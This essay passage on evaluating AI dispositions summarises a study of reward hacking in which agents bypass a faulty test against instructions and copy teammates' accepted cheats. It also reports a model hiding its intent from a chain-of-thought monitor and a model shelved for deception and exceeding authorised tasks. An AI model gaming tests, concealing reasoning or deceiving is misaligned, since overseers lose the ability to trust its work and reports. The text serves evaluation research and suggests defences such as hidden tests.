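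The argument from inability concerns what a model can do, but many safety failures come from what it tends to do. In a failure of *ability*, the model can't produce the right behaviour even when an evaluator gives it every chance. In a failure of *disposition*, it could have behaved correctly but didn't. An evaluator can try to tell them apart by keeping the task the same and changing the circumstances, such as the instructions or what other agents are doing. If the model behaves well in one setting and badly in another, a missing ability is unlikely to be the cause.

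Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this approach to study reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent had a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code that targeted particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

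Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In teams, its agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

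A missing ability can't explain these differences. The agents ran on the same model and had the same rule, and writing "ABORT" takes no programming skill. The high rate in the first round came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

Agents could have copied the cheat from the record because it seemed permitted or because they saw that it worked. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

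Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The network result is weaker evidence that exposure causes cheating, because exposure was no longer random once the first planted cheat had spread.

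The study covers six commercial models, but 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and five of the models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which puts its true cheating rate in this setting below about 3.5%. So this failure is common but not universal, and a developer can apparently train a model to avoid it. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

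Good behaviour can also hide a missing ability. In an earlier study that Vaid cites, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, but warned that a model may copy few cheats only because it has trouble making them work. Vaid considers this unlikely for Opus 5.5, since it recognised the faulty test and reported it every time. But if a model is honest only because it is bad at cheating, a more capable version may be less honest.

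### Why better models may still misbehave

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave better. In September 2026 the company shelved the model's planned October release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Without published scores, outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

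Better ability can reduce some kinds of misbehaviour. A model that can solve a problem honestly has less reason to cheat, and Vaid's faulty tests removed that option. In ordinary work, the share of tasks on which a model successfully cheats is roughly

(1 − s) × c,

where s is the share it solves honestly and c is the chance that it cheats successfully on one of the others. Greater ability raises s, which leaves fewer tasks on which to cheat. It can also raise c, because a stronger model is better at finding flaws in the grading. Suppose s rises from 60% to 90% while c rises from 20% to 80%. The model then cheats on 8% of tasks both before and after. If users respond to the better model by giving it harder work, s falls again and cheating increases.

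In Vaid's experiments, newer models did not consistently cheat less. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of those running the older GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These differences may come from how OpenAI trained each model, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

Training against bad behaviour can also make it harder to detect. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and applied strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. A developer that detects less cheating after such training therefore can't assume that the model is cheating less. A second model may not catch the problem either, since models often share blind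 spots.

For these reasons, a test of ability should give the model every advantage, while a test of disposition should give it a reason and an opportunity to misbehave in a setting that resembles real use. The disposition test should also vary what the model knows about other agents. A company that tested a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent on its own would have seen it cheat 7% of the time, and might then have put it into a team where almost every agent would copy a cheat that had been accepted.

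Some protections don't depend on better models. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings should reach the team before any work is accepted. In the experiments, after a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted.
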